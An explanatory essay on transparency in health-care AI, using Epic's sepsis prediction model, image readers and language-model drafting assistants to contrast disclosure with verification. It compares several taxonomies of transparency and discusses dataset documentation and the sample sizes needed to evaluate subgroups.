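# Data, algorithmic, process and outcome transparency in health AI

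## Health AI tools and the difference between disclosing and verifying

In the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI) for health care, transparency is the demand that people who use, buy or regulate an AI tool, or receive care that involves it, can get the information they need about it. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* (Crossnohere, Elsaid and colleagues, 2022) reviewed fourteen frameworks for medical AI, all of which discuss transparency. The demand is loose enough that a developer can try to meet it by describing the patients in its data, publishing the formula behind a score, describing how its staff built the tool, or attaching a short explanation to every result. Each of these is a disclosure, meaning a statement or document that the developer makes available. Verification is a check by someone other than the developer that a disclosed claim is true.

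### Three kinds of tool

A risk score is a number that software computes from a patient's electronic health record, the hospital's running file of diagnoses, test results, vital signs and drugs. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025) report in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* that 71% of US hospitals in a 2024 survey used predictive AI in their electronic health records, up from 66% a year earlier. Of those hospitals, 80% used models from the vendor of their record system, so the people relying on a score often did not help develop it.

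The Epic Sepsis Model is a much-studied example. Epic Systems, a US company that sells health record software, built it to predict sepsis, which is organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection. Early treatment saves lives. According to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), the software gives each emergency or hospitalized patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score is high enough. By Epic's count, 731 hospitals used the second version in August 2025.

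An image reader takes a scan instead of a record and returns a finding, such as "possible pneumonia" on a chest X-ray, sometimes with the suspicious region marked. Most current readers use deep learning, which passes the image through many layers of simple calculations. *A Conceptual Framework for Applying Ethical Principles of AI to Medical Practice* notes that these readers may improve diagnostic accuracy and reduce radiologists' workload, but that many commercial medical AI systems are proprietary, which prevents inspection of their inner workings.

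The trade outlet HIT Consultant describes language-model assistants in the health record that draft replies to patients' messages for a clinician to review. These assistants are a form of generative AI, the family of models that produce text and images. *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025* (Becker's Hospital Review) reports that 31.5% of US hospitals had generative AI in the record in 2024, and another 24.7% planned to add it within a year. *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026) reports a survey in which physicians' use of AI rose sharply during 2026. Many of them used it to review medical literature and make clinical decisions, though they worried about its accuracy.

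### How developers make a trained model

The developer of a sepsis score starts with data, the records of past patients. The records for the first version of Epic's model came from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

Each past case then needs a label, "had sepsis" or "did not", which the model should learn to predict. It is seldom clear from a record which label is right, so somebody has to choose a rule. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports that the second version of the model learned from Sepsis-3, a consensus definition that combines a suspected infection with worsening organ function. When Wong and colleagues applied Sepsis-3 to hospital records, "suspected infection"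 meant that a clinician had ordered a culture and given antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis everyone missed counts as not having had it.

The developer also chooses the inputs, which are the facts about a patient that the model can use. The second version's inputs include age, diagnoses, laboratory values, vital signs, nursing assessments and medication. During training, a computer repeatedly runs the model on past patients, compares its outputs with the labels, and adjusts the model to reduce the errors. Epic's first version was a penalized logistic regression, roughly a weighted sum of the inputs converted into a probability, and training set the weights. The second is a gradient-boosted tree model, and training builds a long series of small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones.

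The finished model turns a new patient's inputs into a score. Someone must choose the threshold above which the score triggers an alert. A lower threshold catches more sepsis but also causes more false alarms. The right threshold also varies from place to place. At the four US health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, the threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases ranged from 14 to 37 on the same 100-point scale.

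AI tools that read medical images are usually built the same way, with pixels as inputs and doctors' readings as labels. The process differs more for language models, which developers first train to predict the next word in an enormous body of text and then adjust using examples and ratings of good answers. A model that drafts replies isn't trained on a recorded outcome such as "had sepsis" and usually has no threshold, and a single draft can contain both correct and incorrect sentences.

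### Measuring an alert

Suppose a hospital runs a sepsis alert on 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have sepsis. Its sensitivity, the share of patients with sepsis for whom it fires, is 80%. Its specificity, the share of patients without sepsis for whom it does not fire, is 90%. The alert therefore fires for 40 patients with sepsis and 95 without it.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 40 | 95 | 135 |
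| No alert | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The alert catches 40 patients, misses 10, and raises 95 false alarms. Its positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct, is 40 out of 135, or about 30%. A nurse who answers an alert will therefore find no sepsis about seven times in ten, even though both headline figures sound high. Accuracy, the share of all patients whom the tool sorts correctly, is an even worse guide, because an alert that never fired would be right for 950 of the 1,000 patients, more than the 895 this one gets right.

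Predictive value depends on how common the condition is. At a hospital where 20 patients in 1,000 have sepsis, the same alert would produce 16 true alarms and 98 false ones, a predictive value of 14%. In real patient data, with sensitivity held at 60%, Wong and colleagues measured a specificity of 96% at MetroHealth in Cleveland and 88% at Oregon Health & Science University. The predictive value was still lower in Cleveland (20% against 26%), because under 2% of the patients analyzed there had sepsis, compared with over 6% in Oregon. So a vendor cannot give one predictive value that holds for every buyer.

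Because the software rescores patients all day, the results also depend on whether an evaluator counts each hospital stay once or every score separately. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports both for the second version of Epic's model. The positive predictive value was 14.5% per stay and about 4% per score, and the latter means roughly 24 false alerts for every true one. Both figures are correct, but the per-score figure is probably closer to what staff would experience if every high score interrupted them.

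Vendors also often cite the area under the curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 is perfect ranking. Because the measure summarizes performance over all thresholds, it doesn't show how many false alarms occur at the threshold a hospital sets.

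These figures can't be calculated for a language-model assistant until someone decides what counts as an error. An omitted drug allergy and a clumsy greeting are both faults in a drafted reply, but an error rate that counted them together would be of little use.

### Who needs to know what

The bedside clinician has to decide immediately whether to order tests for one patient, start antibiotics or carry on as before. The hospital committee decides whether to switch a tool on, for which wards and at what threshold, and later whether to keep it. Chang and colleagues found that 66% of hospitals using predictive AI held a dedicated committee or task force accountable for evaluating it, often alongside department heads or executives. A regulator decides whether a company may sell a tool and what it may claim for it, without considering a particular ward. Patients decide whether to accept care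 that a tool has influenced or ask for a second opinion.

People in different roles want different information about health AI tools. *Clearing the Fog*, a review of ethical issues in AI-based medical devices, describes a case study in which designers cared most about validating the algorithm, while clinicians and patients wanted to understand, at least roughly, how the system worked. Guidance has not served all groups equally. Of the fourteen frameworks that Crossnohere and colleagues reviewed, three list patients among their intended readers and two list health-care organizations.

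Crossnohere and colleagues define transparency by how openly and thoroughly information reaches the public and the scientific community. By that standard, a thousand-page technical file is more transparent than a one-page summary. *Moral transparency of and concerning algorithmic tools* (Hayes, van de Poel and Steen, 2022) offers a definition that suits the four decisions better. It treats transparency as always being of something, for some audience and for some purpose. Transparency exists when relevant and understandable information is available and accessible to that audience and sufficient for that purpose.

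Each of those conditions can fail separately, as the invented alert's false-alarm rate shows. If nobody has measured the rate, the information is not available. If the vendor has measured it but not shared it, the information is available but the hospital has no access to it. A table of error rates at every possible threshold may be accessible but too detailed for a busy nurse to interpret. A clearly presented figure from another hospital may be irrelevant to the ward using the alert. The same document can therefore be transparent to a committee's statistician but not to the patient whom the statistician's decision affects.

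Hayes and colleagues also distinguish transparency from openness, which is an attitude of the organization. A leak can make a company transparent even if it was never open. Where trade secrets or patients' privacy are at stake, they think giving full access to a trustworthy auditor with real powers, rather than to everyone, may be enough. The weakness of such a definition is that someone has to specify the audience and purpose, and a developer who does so has a reason to choose ones that are easy to satisfy.

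### True, understandable, checked

Suppose the vendor of the invented alert prints "specificity 90%" on its fact sheet. This discloses a figure that may well be true, but it explains little, because few readers will work out from it that 95 of every 135 alerts are false. An on-screen message that reads "high score because of fast heart rate and raised lactate" is easy to understand, but it may misdescribe what drove the score. Weiner, Dankwa-Mullan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Ethical challenges and evolving strategies in the integration of artificial intelligence* that AI-generated explanations are often inaccurate or misleading. Verification is a separate task. The hospital could run the alert silently for two months, establish which patients developed sepsis, and compare them with the patients the alert flagged. It could do this without seeing the formula.

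The first version of Epic's sepsis model shows how much a disclosed figure can differ from a verified one. Epic's fact sheet gave an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*. Hundreds of hospitals had already installed the model when a University of Michigan team tested it on 38,455 hospitalizations. The team's paper, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021), reported 0.63, not very far above the 0.5 expected from chance.

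The fact sheet may have been accurate on its own terms. In *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, published by IHPI, the university's health policy institute, one of the Michigan researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides differed over the definition and timing of sepsis. Epic had defined sepsis using billing codes, which he considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful. The difference in definition probably does not explain the whole gap in accuracy, since the model may also have performed worse at new hospitals. A disclosed figure can be honest and easy to read yet measure something other than what readers assume, and here it took an outside check to reveal the mismatch.

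The second version fared better. Epic reported an area under the curve of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites, and the 2026 study by Wong and colleagues confirmed the claim, finding 0.82 to 0.92 at four health systems. But only 13% to 26% of alerts were correct when the threshold was set to catch 60% of cases and each stay was counted once, so a committee that looked only at the area under the curve would have been unprepared for the false alarms. All four systems had also tuned the model on their own past patients before switching it on, so the results do not carry over to a hospital that skips this step. The study verified the reported area under the curve but was not designed to measure clinical outcomes, such as whether fewer patients died.

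A clinician who reads a language-model assistant's draft reply before sending it is checking that one draft. This is easy to mistake for an evaluation of the tool, but even a careful reading does not establish how often the tool's drafts contain a dangerous error, or how often tired readers miss one. Finding out requires someone to collect a sample of drafts, agree on what counts as dangerous, and grade them.

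Developers sometimes gather their disclosures in a model card, a short structured document stating a model's purpose, data, performance and limits. Weiner and colleagues, drawing on earlier work, distinguish four kinds of transparency. Data transparency means disclosing where a model's data came from and which patients they represent. Algorithmic transparency means disclosing the model's structure, inputs, weights or rules, and assumptions. Process transparency means disclosing the steps people took to develop the tool, including the choices they made. Outcome transparency means disclosing how the tool generates its results, usually by explaining one output.

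## Where the four kinds of transparency come from

Weiner and colleagues define the four kinds in one sentence of a review of AI ethics in clinical practice, published in *PLOS Digital Health* in April 2025. Data transparency is "clarity on data sources and representativeness", algorithmic transparency is "insights into model structure and assumptions", process transparency is "disclosure of development steps, including human interventions", and outcome transparency is "explanation of how results are generated". They return to data and process transparency once, in a remark about small samples and self-serving choices of data. They don't apply all four kinds to any one medical tool.

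Only the definition of process transparency explicitly requires disclosure. Whether a developer has provided "clarity" or "insights" depends on what each reader understands. It is much easier to check whether a developer has provided a description of its patients or a list of the model's inputs, so it is practical to read all four definitions as requiring disclosure. The heading above the list also includes "the ability to verify results", but a developer could satisfy all four definitions without letting anyone outside the company check its claims.

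### The paper behind the list

The list has one reference, and it isn't about medicine. In *Detecting Bias*, Seymour (2018) asked whether an algorithm has to be transparent to be fair. The paper was part of a workshop on bias in information systems, held alongside a larger conference in Sheffield in March 2018 (*Proceedings of the International Workshop on Bias in Information, Algorithms, and Systems*, 2018).

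Seymour's abstract starts from the common advice that more transparency will cure unfair algorithms. Seymour objects that many of the most effective models, such as neural networks, can have millions of variables, more than a person can understand. The paper then "decomposes the quest for transparency" and uses technical examples to examine two of the options, transparent algorithms and transparent outcomes, with human decision-making as the baseline. Seymour concludes that transparent outcomes are the way forward and that the quest for transparent algorithms is "a lost cause". The phrase "two of the options" suggests a longer list, possibly of four, but the abstract names only these two. It doesn't mention data or process transparency, and it doesn't define its terms.

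Weiner and colleagues recommend four kinds of transparency to make AI less of a black box, but Seymour, the only source they cite for the list, thought one of them was not worth pursuing. They don't discuss this disagreement, which may be smaller than it looks. Seymour was asking about fairness, and by "outcomes" he may have meant the pattern of results across many people rather than an explanation of one output. His objection also applies to some tools much more than others. A statistician could read a table of the weights in the first version of Epic's sepsis model, which was roughly a weighted sum, but nobody can read the weights of a large language model that way.

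The list is thinly sourced but can still be useful, because a set of categories isn't a finding that could turn out false. It is useful if real documents and requests fit into it fairly easily. But nothing in either paper suggests that anyone chose these four categories by asking clinicians, hospitals or patients what they needed to know, or checked that four were enough. Comparing the list with others is an easy way to look for gaps.

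### How other lists divide the ground

There are many lists of kinds of transparency, partly because the word on its own has caused problems. In *Users are the North Star for AI Transparency*, Mei, Saxon and colleagues (2023) complain that the term has too many meanings to express precise policy aims. They say policymakers make vague demands, and practitioners respond with solutions that may not address the concerns behind those demands.

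*Transparency, Fairness, Data Protection, Neutrality* (2019), a paper on data management, argues that transparency about an algorithmic process means little without transparency about data. It describes publishing the source code as a narrow reading of algorithmic transparency. For example, the program that grows a gradient-boosted tree model is much the same whether it learns to predict sepsis or unpaid loans, and the patient records and labels make the result a sepsis model. Publishing those records would expose the patients in them. The paper acknowledges this tension and calls instead for a description of the dataset's statistical properties, an account of how people produced it, and evidence that it suits the particular decision.

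Algorithmic transparency can be split further. *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, a philosophy paper about scientific computing, separates the algorithm, the code that implements it, and the way the code runs on particular hardware and data. For example, a hospital's laboratory system might send lactate values in a unit that its sepsis software doesn't expect. The scores would be wrong even if the formula were sound and the code followed it faithfully, and someone inspecting only the formula and the code could not tell why. Weiner and colleagues' "model structure and assumptions" covers the formula and arguably the code, but hardly how the code runs.

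Nicholas Diakopoulos proposed a similar list in 2016, about nine years before the four-part one. Its five aspects, as given in *Towards Enhancing Data Equity in Public Health Data Science* (Wang, Boyd and colleagues, 2025), are human involvement, data, the model, inference, and the presence of an algorithm. Data and the model match Weiner and colleagues' data and algorithmic transparency. Human involvement overlaps with process transparency, and inference, meaning what the model concludes about a case, is closest to outcome transparency. The presence of an algorithm has no counterpart in the four-part list.

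*Transparency of What?* proposes a different set of four: use, data, model and decision transparency. Use transparency discloses an algorithm's goals and uses, and decision transparency explains the rationale behind its decisions. This set has no separate category for the development process. Data transparency includes how developers processed the data, so the rule for labeling past patients might fit there, but it's unclear where a developer should report how it chose an alert threshold.

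Two other divisions have only two parts each, and they put the boundary in different places. Leslie (2019), in *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety*, a guide for the public sector published by the UK's Alan Turing Institute, distinguishes process transparency from outcome transparency. Weiner and colleagues use the same names, but Leslie's definitions require more. Process transparency means being able to demonstrate that ethics, fairness and safety were considered throughout design and implementation. Outcome transparency means explaining in plain language how and why the model behaved as it did in a specific case, and then showing that the result was ethically permissible, fair and worthy of public trust.

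A vendor could meet Weiner and colleagues' definition of process transparency by stating that it labeled its sepsis cases from billing codes because the codes were cheap to obtain. Leslie would want the vendor to show that this choice was defensible. A hospital that asks for "process transparency" without saying whose definition it means could therefore get an account of the vendor's choices without the justification it wanted.

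Leslie has no separate category for data. He treats fairness in the data as something a team must demonstrate about its process, and he includes a dataset factsheet among the documents on his map of transparency. He puts the choice of an interpretable model under outcome transparency, because that choice determines what the team can later explain. *Integrating trust into artificial intelligence for medicine*, which uses diabetes as its example, instead separates how AI tools make decisions from how people govern them. It puts the choice of algorithm under governance, together with data sources and audits of performance and bias.

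Ahmed, Okesanya and colleagues (2025), in *The ethics of data mining in healthcare*, use three levels of transparency: dataset documentation, model interpretability, and audit logging after deployment. An audit log stores the tool's predictions, ideally with the factors that drove each one, so that a hospital's quality team can trace a strange result to its cause. Most of their examples of interpretability are methods for explaining single predictions, so the interpretability level covers much of what Weiner and colleagues divide between algorithmic and outcome transparency. Ahmed and colleagues say interpretability alone is insufficient, and they add model cards, version control, external-validation reports and time-stamped prediction logs.

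These divisions all classify transparency by what someone discloses. Kiseleva, Kotzinos and De Hert (2022), in *Transparency of AI in Healthcare as a Multilayered System of Accountabilities*, instead classify it by who receives the information, so any of the four kinds can appear in any of their layers. The table shows roughly how the parts of each division match the four kinds, though some placements are debatable.

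| Division | Data | Algorithmic | Process | Outcome | Outside the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diakopoulos, as listed by Wang and colleagues | Data | Model | Human involvement | Inference | Presence of an algorithm |
| *Transparency of What?* | Data | Model | No separate kind | Decision | Use |
| Ahmed and colleagues | Dataset documentation | Model interpretability | No separate level | Model interpretability | Audit logs after deployment |
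| Leslie | Under process | Under outcome | Process | Outcome | Duty to justify process and result |
| *Integrating trust into artificial intelligence for medicine* | Under governance | Under governance | Governance | How tools make decisions | Audits of performance and bias |
| Kiseleva and colleagues | Any layer | Any layer | Any layer | Any layer | Who receives the information |

Data transparency is the most consistent of the four kinds. Every scheme that divides transparency by content into more than two parts has a separate category for it, under nearly the same name. The line between algorithmic and outcome transparency is less consistent, since Leslie's categories and those of Ahmed and colleagues both cross it. Process transparency is the hardest to match across schemes, and its name may have a different meaning where it recurs.

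### Sorting by audience

Kiseleva and colleagues derived their layers of transparency from law. They examined ten European Union laws that impose transparency rules and found that none defines the word. The laws associate transparency with a range of actions, such as explaining, reporting to authorities, keeping records and giving access to documents. Kiseleva and colleagues therefore treat transparency as a broad term for many measures, and they ask who owes which measure to whom.

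Their "insider" layer is the developers' understanding of the system they built. The "internal" layer runs from developers to health professionals, and the "external" layer runs from health professionals to patients. They describe a ripple effect among the layers. A doctor can't make a tool transparent to a patient if the developer hasn't made it transparent to the doctor, and the developer can't do that without understanding the tool. In the other direction, what patients have to know shapes what doctors must ask of developers.

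This argument is persuasive for questions about how a tool works. If a patient asks why the sepsis alert fired, a nurse can pass on little beyond what the vendor has supplied. With a large language model, even the developers may have no explanation to pass on, since they often can't say why it wrote one sentence and not another. But Kiseleva and colleagues overstate the case when they call the outer layers impossible without the inner ones. The Michigan researchers did not need Epic's formula to measure how well the first sepsis model ranked patients, and a hospital could share such a result with its patients even if the vendor explained nothing.

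The internal layer is also rather broad, because Kiseleva and colleagues extend it to everyone other than patients who influences care, including public authorities and device manufacturers. It therefore groups bedside nurses, who have seconds to read a message, with regulators, who can spend months on a technical file. *Operationalising Inclusion for Participatory Design* nonetheless uses the layers to consider what different groups need to know when patients and clinicians help design AI tools.

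Attention to the audience is older than medical AI, and *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (2025) traces it to research on open government. Meijer (2014) described a "relational" transparency that opens up inner workings for particular observers. Heald (2012) distinguished nominal from effective transparency. Information that its recipients cannot understand or use provides only nominal transparency. *Transparency in artificial intelligence* makes a similar point about algorithms, citing Kemper and Kolkman's argument that transparency needs a "critical audience", roughly people with the skill and motive to question what they are told.

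A framework needs to sort transparency both by what is disclosed and by who receives it. For example, people need different information about the training data for Epic's first model. A regulator may want full tables of the patients' ages, sexes and diagnoses. A hospital committee wants to know how closely those patients resemble its own. A nurse may need a one-line warning on the screen that the model learned from few people like the patient being treated, and the patient may only need to hear that from the nurse.

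If a framework specified only the content, the vendor could post the full tables on a website and consider everyone informed. If it specified only the audiences, the vendor would have to tell the nurse something, but could offer a general paragraph about machine learning that left out the data and the threshold. Kiseleva and colleagues recognize both problems, and their full scheme covers what, when, how and why as well as who and to whom.

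Crossnohere and colleagues sorted the advice in their fourteen frameworks by the stage of a tool's life. Thirteen addressed transparency during development and reporting, but only four addressed it during surveillance, the monitoring after a tool is in use. The four-part list also concentrates on the period before release, since data, algorithmic and process transparency mostly describe things that a developer settles by then. Those descriptions can go out of date. Once a hospital tunes a model on its own patients, as four health systems did with Epic's second version, the vendor's general account of the training data and weights no longer fully describes the model in use.

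### Notice and measured performance

A patient could have access to all four disclosures and still not know that a language model had drafted the message from her doctor. The list in *Towards a multi-stakeholder value-based assessment framework for algorithmic systems* (2022) covers this by including notifying people whenever they are subject to an algorithmic system or interacting with one, and Diakopoulos's "presence of an algorithm" appears to serve the same purpose.

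Weiner and colleagues raise the issue outside their account of transparency. Under accountability, they mention that it is unsettled whether organizations must disclose their use of AI in shared decision-making. Under consent, they report a study in which patients considered the use of AI more important when a physician consulted it instead of a human radiologist. This is some evidence that notice matters to patients in its own right.

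The four kinds probably leave out whether a tool was used in a patient's care because they mostly describe what a developer knows about its product. The hospital or clinician knows whether the tool was used. Kiseleva and colleagues draw on a European Parliament report that separates transparency of algorithms from transparency of their use, and they point out that the technical difficulty lies in the algorithm. A hospital that cannot explain a neural network can still tell patients that it used one. In practice, patients also need to know about a tool before they can ask about the rest, such as where its data came from.

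Measured performance is the larger gap. The area under the curve on Epic's fact sheet doesn't clearly fit any of the four kinds. It doesn't show where the data came from or how the model is built, and it doesn't explain any one patient's score. Process transparency is an imperfect fit even though testing is a development step, because a developer could describe its testing in detail and leave out the result. It also wouldn't cover the Michigan team's lower figure, which came from outsiders.

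Several accounts of transparency in medicine include performance figures. Ahmed and colleagues include external-validation reports, and *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* asks developers to report performance characteristics, known limitations and intended use. Intended use is especially important for a language model because, unlike a sepsis score, the same model might be used to draft replies, summarize a record or suggest a diagnosis, and its error rate on one of these tasks is little guide to its performance on the others.

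Weiner and colleagues discuss this kind of evidence only in relation to bias. They report that among AI imaging products from November 2021 cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration, only 64% used clinical data for validation, and only 34% had validation from more than one institution. A company whose product was among the 36% not validated on clinical data could fully describe its data, model and development steps without revealing how well the product works on patients, because the company might not know.

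*Piloting a Survey-Based Assessment of Transparency and Trustworthiness* used a survey to score disclosures about three medical AI tools. The questions covered intended use, training and validation, ethical considerations and recommendations for deployment. Each answer scored 0, 0.5 or 1 for giving none, part or all of the information requested. Two tools scored 67% and the third 59%, and the main obstacles to disclosure seemed to be business constraints and limited information about datasets from outside sources. The totals are hard to use on their own because two tools with the same score could be missing different answers, and a missing validation result should matter more to a hospital than a missing paragraph on ethics.

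## Data transparency

Data transparency means disclosing where a model's data came from and which patients they represent. Epic's first sepsis model has been described as trained on more than 400,000 encounters at three health systems. This description gives little detail. It includes the number of encounters but not the number of patients, which wards the encounters came from, how many of the patients were over 80, or how many had sepsis.

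### What a full disclosure contains

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed the best-known template for documenting data, modeled on the datasheets that give electronic components' operating characteristics and test results. Its questions cover a dataset's purpose, contents, collection, cleaning, labeling, suitable uses, distribution and maintenance. Gebru and colleagues worded the questions to discourage yes-or-no answers. They also want people to write the answers themselves rather than generate them automatically, because the writing is supposed to make dataset creators think about their choices.

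The international project STANDING Together built partly on this idea to produce guidance for health data. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) presents the project's 29 recommendations. Eighteen cover what dataset creators should document, and eleven cover how developers should use datasets. For example, developers should name in advance the groups that a tool might serve badly, report its performance in each, and then look for problems in groups they had not thought of.

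Taken together, the two documents suggest roughly the following contents for a full disclosure.

| Item | What the developer states | What a reader might otherwise miss |
|---|---|---|
| Sources and dates | Which hospitals, clinics or trials, in which years, with which equipment | A new blood test or scanner has changed the data since |
| Inclusion rules | Which patients the dataset covers and how the developer sampled them | All the patients came from large city hospitals |
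| Demographic make-up | Number of patients in each group, who recorded the group, and how many are "other" or "unknown" | A group is absent, or hidden inside "other" |
| Missing values | How much is missing in each group, and whether the developer filled gaps with estimates | Patients who can't afford to travel to appointments have emptier records |
| Label distribution | Number of patients with and without the condition, overall and by group | A large group contains very few sick patients |
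| Consent and license | What patients heard about the use of their data, and which uses the license permits | Patients never agreed to a commercial use |
| Training and test split | Which patients the model learned from, which ones tested it, and how the developer divided them | The same patient appears in both parts |

The split between training and test data matters because a model usually does better on cases it has already seen. If a developer divides a set of chest X-rays by image instead of by patient, the same patient's X-rays can appear in both parts, and the test score will probably be too high. Gebru and colleagues ask for the split and the reasons behind it, while none of the 18 documentation items in STANDING Together is devoted to the split. Those items cover demographic groups in more detail, including whether patients reported their own ethnicity or somebody else assigned it.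 Alderman and colleagues recommend using their list alongside datasheets, which seems right.

STANDING Together has broad support, but that support is weaker evidence than it first appears. In the first online round, 194 people voted. An item would be dropped only if at least 75% of voters wanted to exclude it, and no item reached that threshold. A meeting of 26 people later removed three items and added one. The project also didn't test whether tools built from well-documented data work better.

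Dataset documentation tends to be weakest on how the data were collected and processed. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) examined public datasets and found that the sections on uses were the most complete and those on collection and processing the least. In health care, Ng, Kapur and colleagues (2022) report in *The AI life cycle* that the published context is usually limited to the name of the clinical site and a list of patient characteristics. Patients drop out of a dataset during collection and processing, so the documentation may describe the remaining patients carefully without indicating who is missing.

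### Representative of whom, in what, and for which use

A dataset can only represent a particular population, in particular variables, well enough for a particular use. A developer who calls a dataset representative without specifying all three gives readers little information.

It is easy to compare a dataset with the wrong population. Alderman and colleagues use the "intended use population", meaning the people for whom the manufacturer says the tool is suitable, which is a better standard than the world's population. Wang and colleagues calculate that 87% of participants in genome-wide association studies, which search for genetic variants linked to disease, had European ancestry, compared with about 9% of the world's population. They also find that the United States and the United Kingdom, with about 5% of the world's people, account for roughly half of published research on electronic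 health records. These imbalances are serious for a genetic test that a company plans to sell worldwide. They matter less to a hospital in Cleveland, because its patients don't resemble the world's population.

A dataset's patients can match a hospital's own in age, sex and ethnic background even though most of the data come from intensive care or from a different make of scanner. Whether a dataset is suitable also depends on how the tool will be used. Patients in a clinical trial had to meet the trial's entry criteria, so their records may suit a tool for similar patients but be a poor basis for one that screens everyone who enters an emergency department.

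Developers often report representation as a percentage, such as "4% of patients were from this minority group, as in the general population". Matching the population's shares can make it harder to include enough cases from each group, which is a separate requirement.

Suppose that 4% of a hospital's patients belong to a minority group and that 5% of patients in every group have sepsis. To evaluate a sepsis tool, a developer assembles a test set of 10,000 patients with exactly these proportions. It contains 400 minority patients, 20 of whom have sepsis. The tool finds 16 of the 20, a sensitivity of 80%.

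With so few cases, chance could easily have moved that figure. The 95% confidence interval is the range of true sensitivities that are reasonably compatible with the result. The Wilson method, which suits small samples, gives its two ends as

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the measured sensitivity (0.80), n is the number of diseased patients (20), and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The result runs from about 58% to 92%. So the tool might miss two in five minority patients with sepsis, or fewer than one in ten. The test set also has 480 other patients with sepsis, and if the tool found 80% of them too, the interval would be only 76% to 83%.

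To estimate the minority figure to within about 5 points either way, the developer would need roughly 250 minority patients with sepsis, which means including about 5,000 minority patients. If they made up only 4% of the test set, it would need 125,000 patients in total. The developer would need far fewer patients if it deliberately included extra minority patients, reported each group separately, and weighted the groups by their real shares in the overall figure. The test set would then be less representative of the hospital's population but more useful. The number of diseased patients in each group is therefore much more informative than the percentage of minority patients, which proves little whether it is high or low.

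A good overall figure doesn't fill the gap. In the same test set, a tool that found 400 of the 480 other patients and none of the 20 minority patients would still have an overall sensitivity of 80%. Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026), in *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, give the general rule. If overall sensitivity is S and a group makes up a share x of the patients, the group's sensitivity could be as low as

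1 − (1 − S)/x

because all the misses might fall in that group. (Strictly, x should be the group's share of the patients who have the disease.) Their example is Lunit Insight CXR, a commercial chest X-ray reader. Its sensitivity averaged 84% across the studies they collected, and women made up 47% of the patients, so its sensitivity for women could in principle be 66%. For a group that makes up 14% of patients, the floor is zero whenever overall sensitivity is below about 85%. These are worst cases and not estimates, since a tool is unlikely to put all its errors in one group. But the average can't rule them out.

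Test sets are often too small to compare performance across demographic groups. Walston and colleagues calculate that checking a tuberculosis reader separately in men and women, with 10% of patients infected and a target sensitivity of 90%, requires about 139 infected patients of each sex, or 2,800 patients in all. One published study had 1,232. They suspect that 14 of the 21 tuberculosis datasets they examined are too small for this comparison. Of the 545 studies of commercial radiology tools in their review, only 77 gave both patient counts and results for any demographic group. *Machine learning evaluation of pneumonia severity* used a test set of 814 patients that included two American Indian or Alaska Native patients and three Pacific Islanders. The researchers sensibly left both groups out of their bias analysis, but those five people still count toward the dataset's diversity in its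 demographic table.

### Does the training mix predict performance?

The examples so far concern test data. Ethics frameworks usually emphasize training data more, on the theory that a model will perform worse for groups that are poorly represented in that data. Recent studies have reached conflicting findings on this, so a table of the training patients may not reliably show which groups are at risk of worse performance.

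Some studies support the theory that models perform better for groups that are better represented in their training data. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) tested an image-reading model on three public datasets. The model performed better for men than for women in all three, and best for patients aged 40 to 64. These results closely followed the make-up of the training data, but this is a correlation, and the oldest patients' scans may simply be harder to read. *The influence of sample size and covariate distributions on neuroanatomical normative modeling* provides stronger evidence because the researchers controlled the mix of sexes, training models of normal brain anatomy on men and women in ratios of up to ten to one. Errors tended to be lower for the majority sex, and the gap grew with the imbalance, although the effect of sex balance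 was fairly small.

*Pancreatic cancer risk prediction using deep sequential modeling* reports an area under the curve of 0.901 for White patients and 0.870 for Black patients, who were fewer in the database. Women were also fewer than men, but the model scored slightly higher for them (0.900, against 0.892 for men). The paper suggests uneven representation as a plausible cause of the gaps, but on this measure it could explain only the racial gap.

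Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, ran the most direct test. They took models already trained on a random sample of a dataset and trained them further on 11 equally sized versions of it, in which one group's share rose from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. For a chest X-ray model, the share of older patients made no difference, and the model was as accurate for them even when the further training included none of their images. For a model that classified skin lesions, one characteristic did matter, which was the source collection an image came from. The model was almost 10% less accurate on one source when the further training included none of that source's images.

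Their explanation is that a model turns each image into a long list of numbers before it decides, and that the training mix matters when those lists look different for different groups. They prove a version of this. Let ε measure how far apart two groups' lists are, among patients with the same label, on a scale from 0 to 1. If two models differ only in the group mix used to train their final step, then

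change in a group's accuracy ≤ 2ε + change in overall accuracy

If the model represents men and women almost identically, adding more women to the data can't change its accuracy for women by much. The theorem's bound on this change is often loose in practice. In a test with handwritten digits, the distance between low and high digits was 0.17, which would allow a change of 34 points. The experiments are therefore more persuasive than the theorem. They found that accuracy was more sensitive to the mix of groups in the data when the model separated those groups more. When the team adapted two large radiology models, balancing the data by sex or race had little effect, while balancing it by type of procedure or camera view raised average accuracy within groups by about 3 points.

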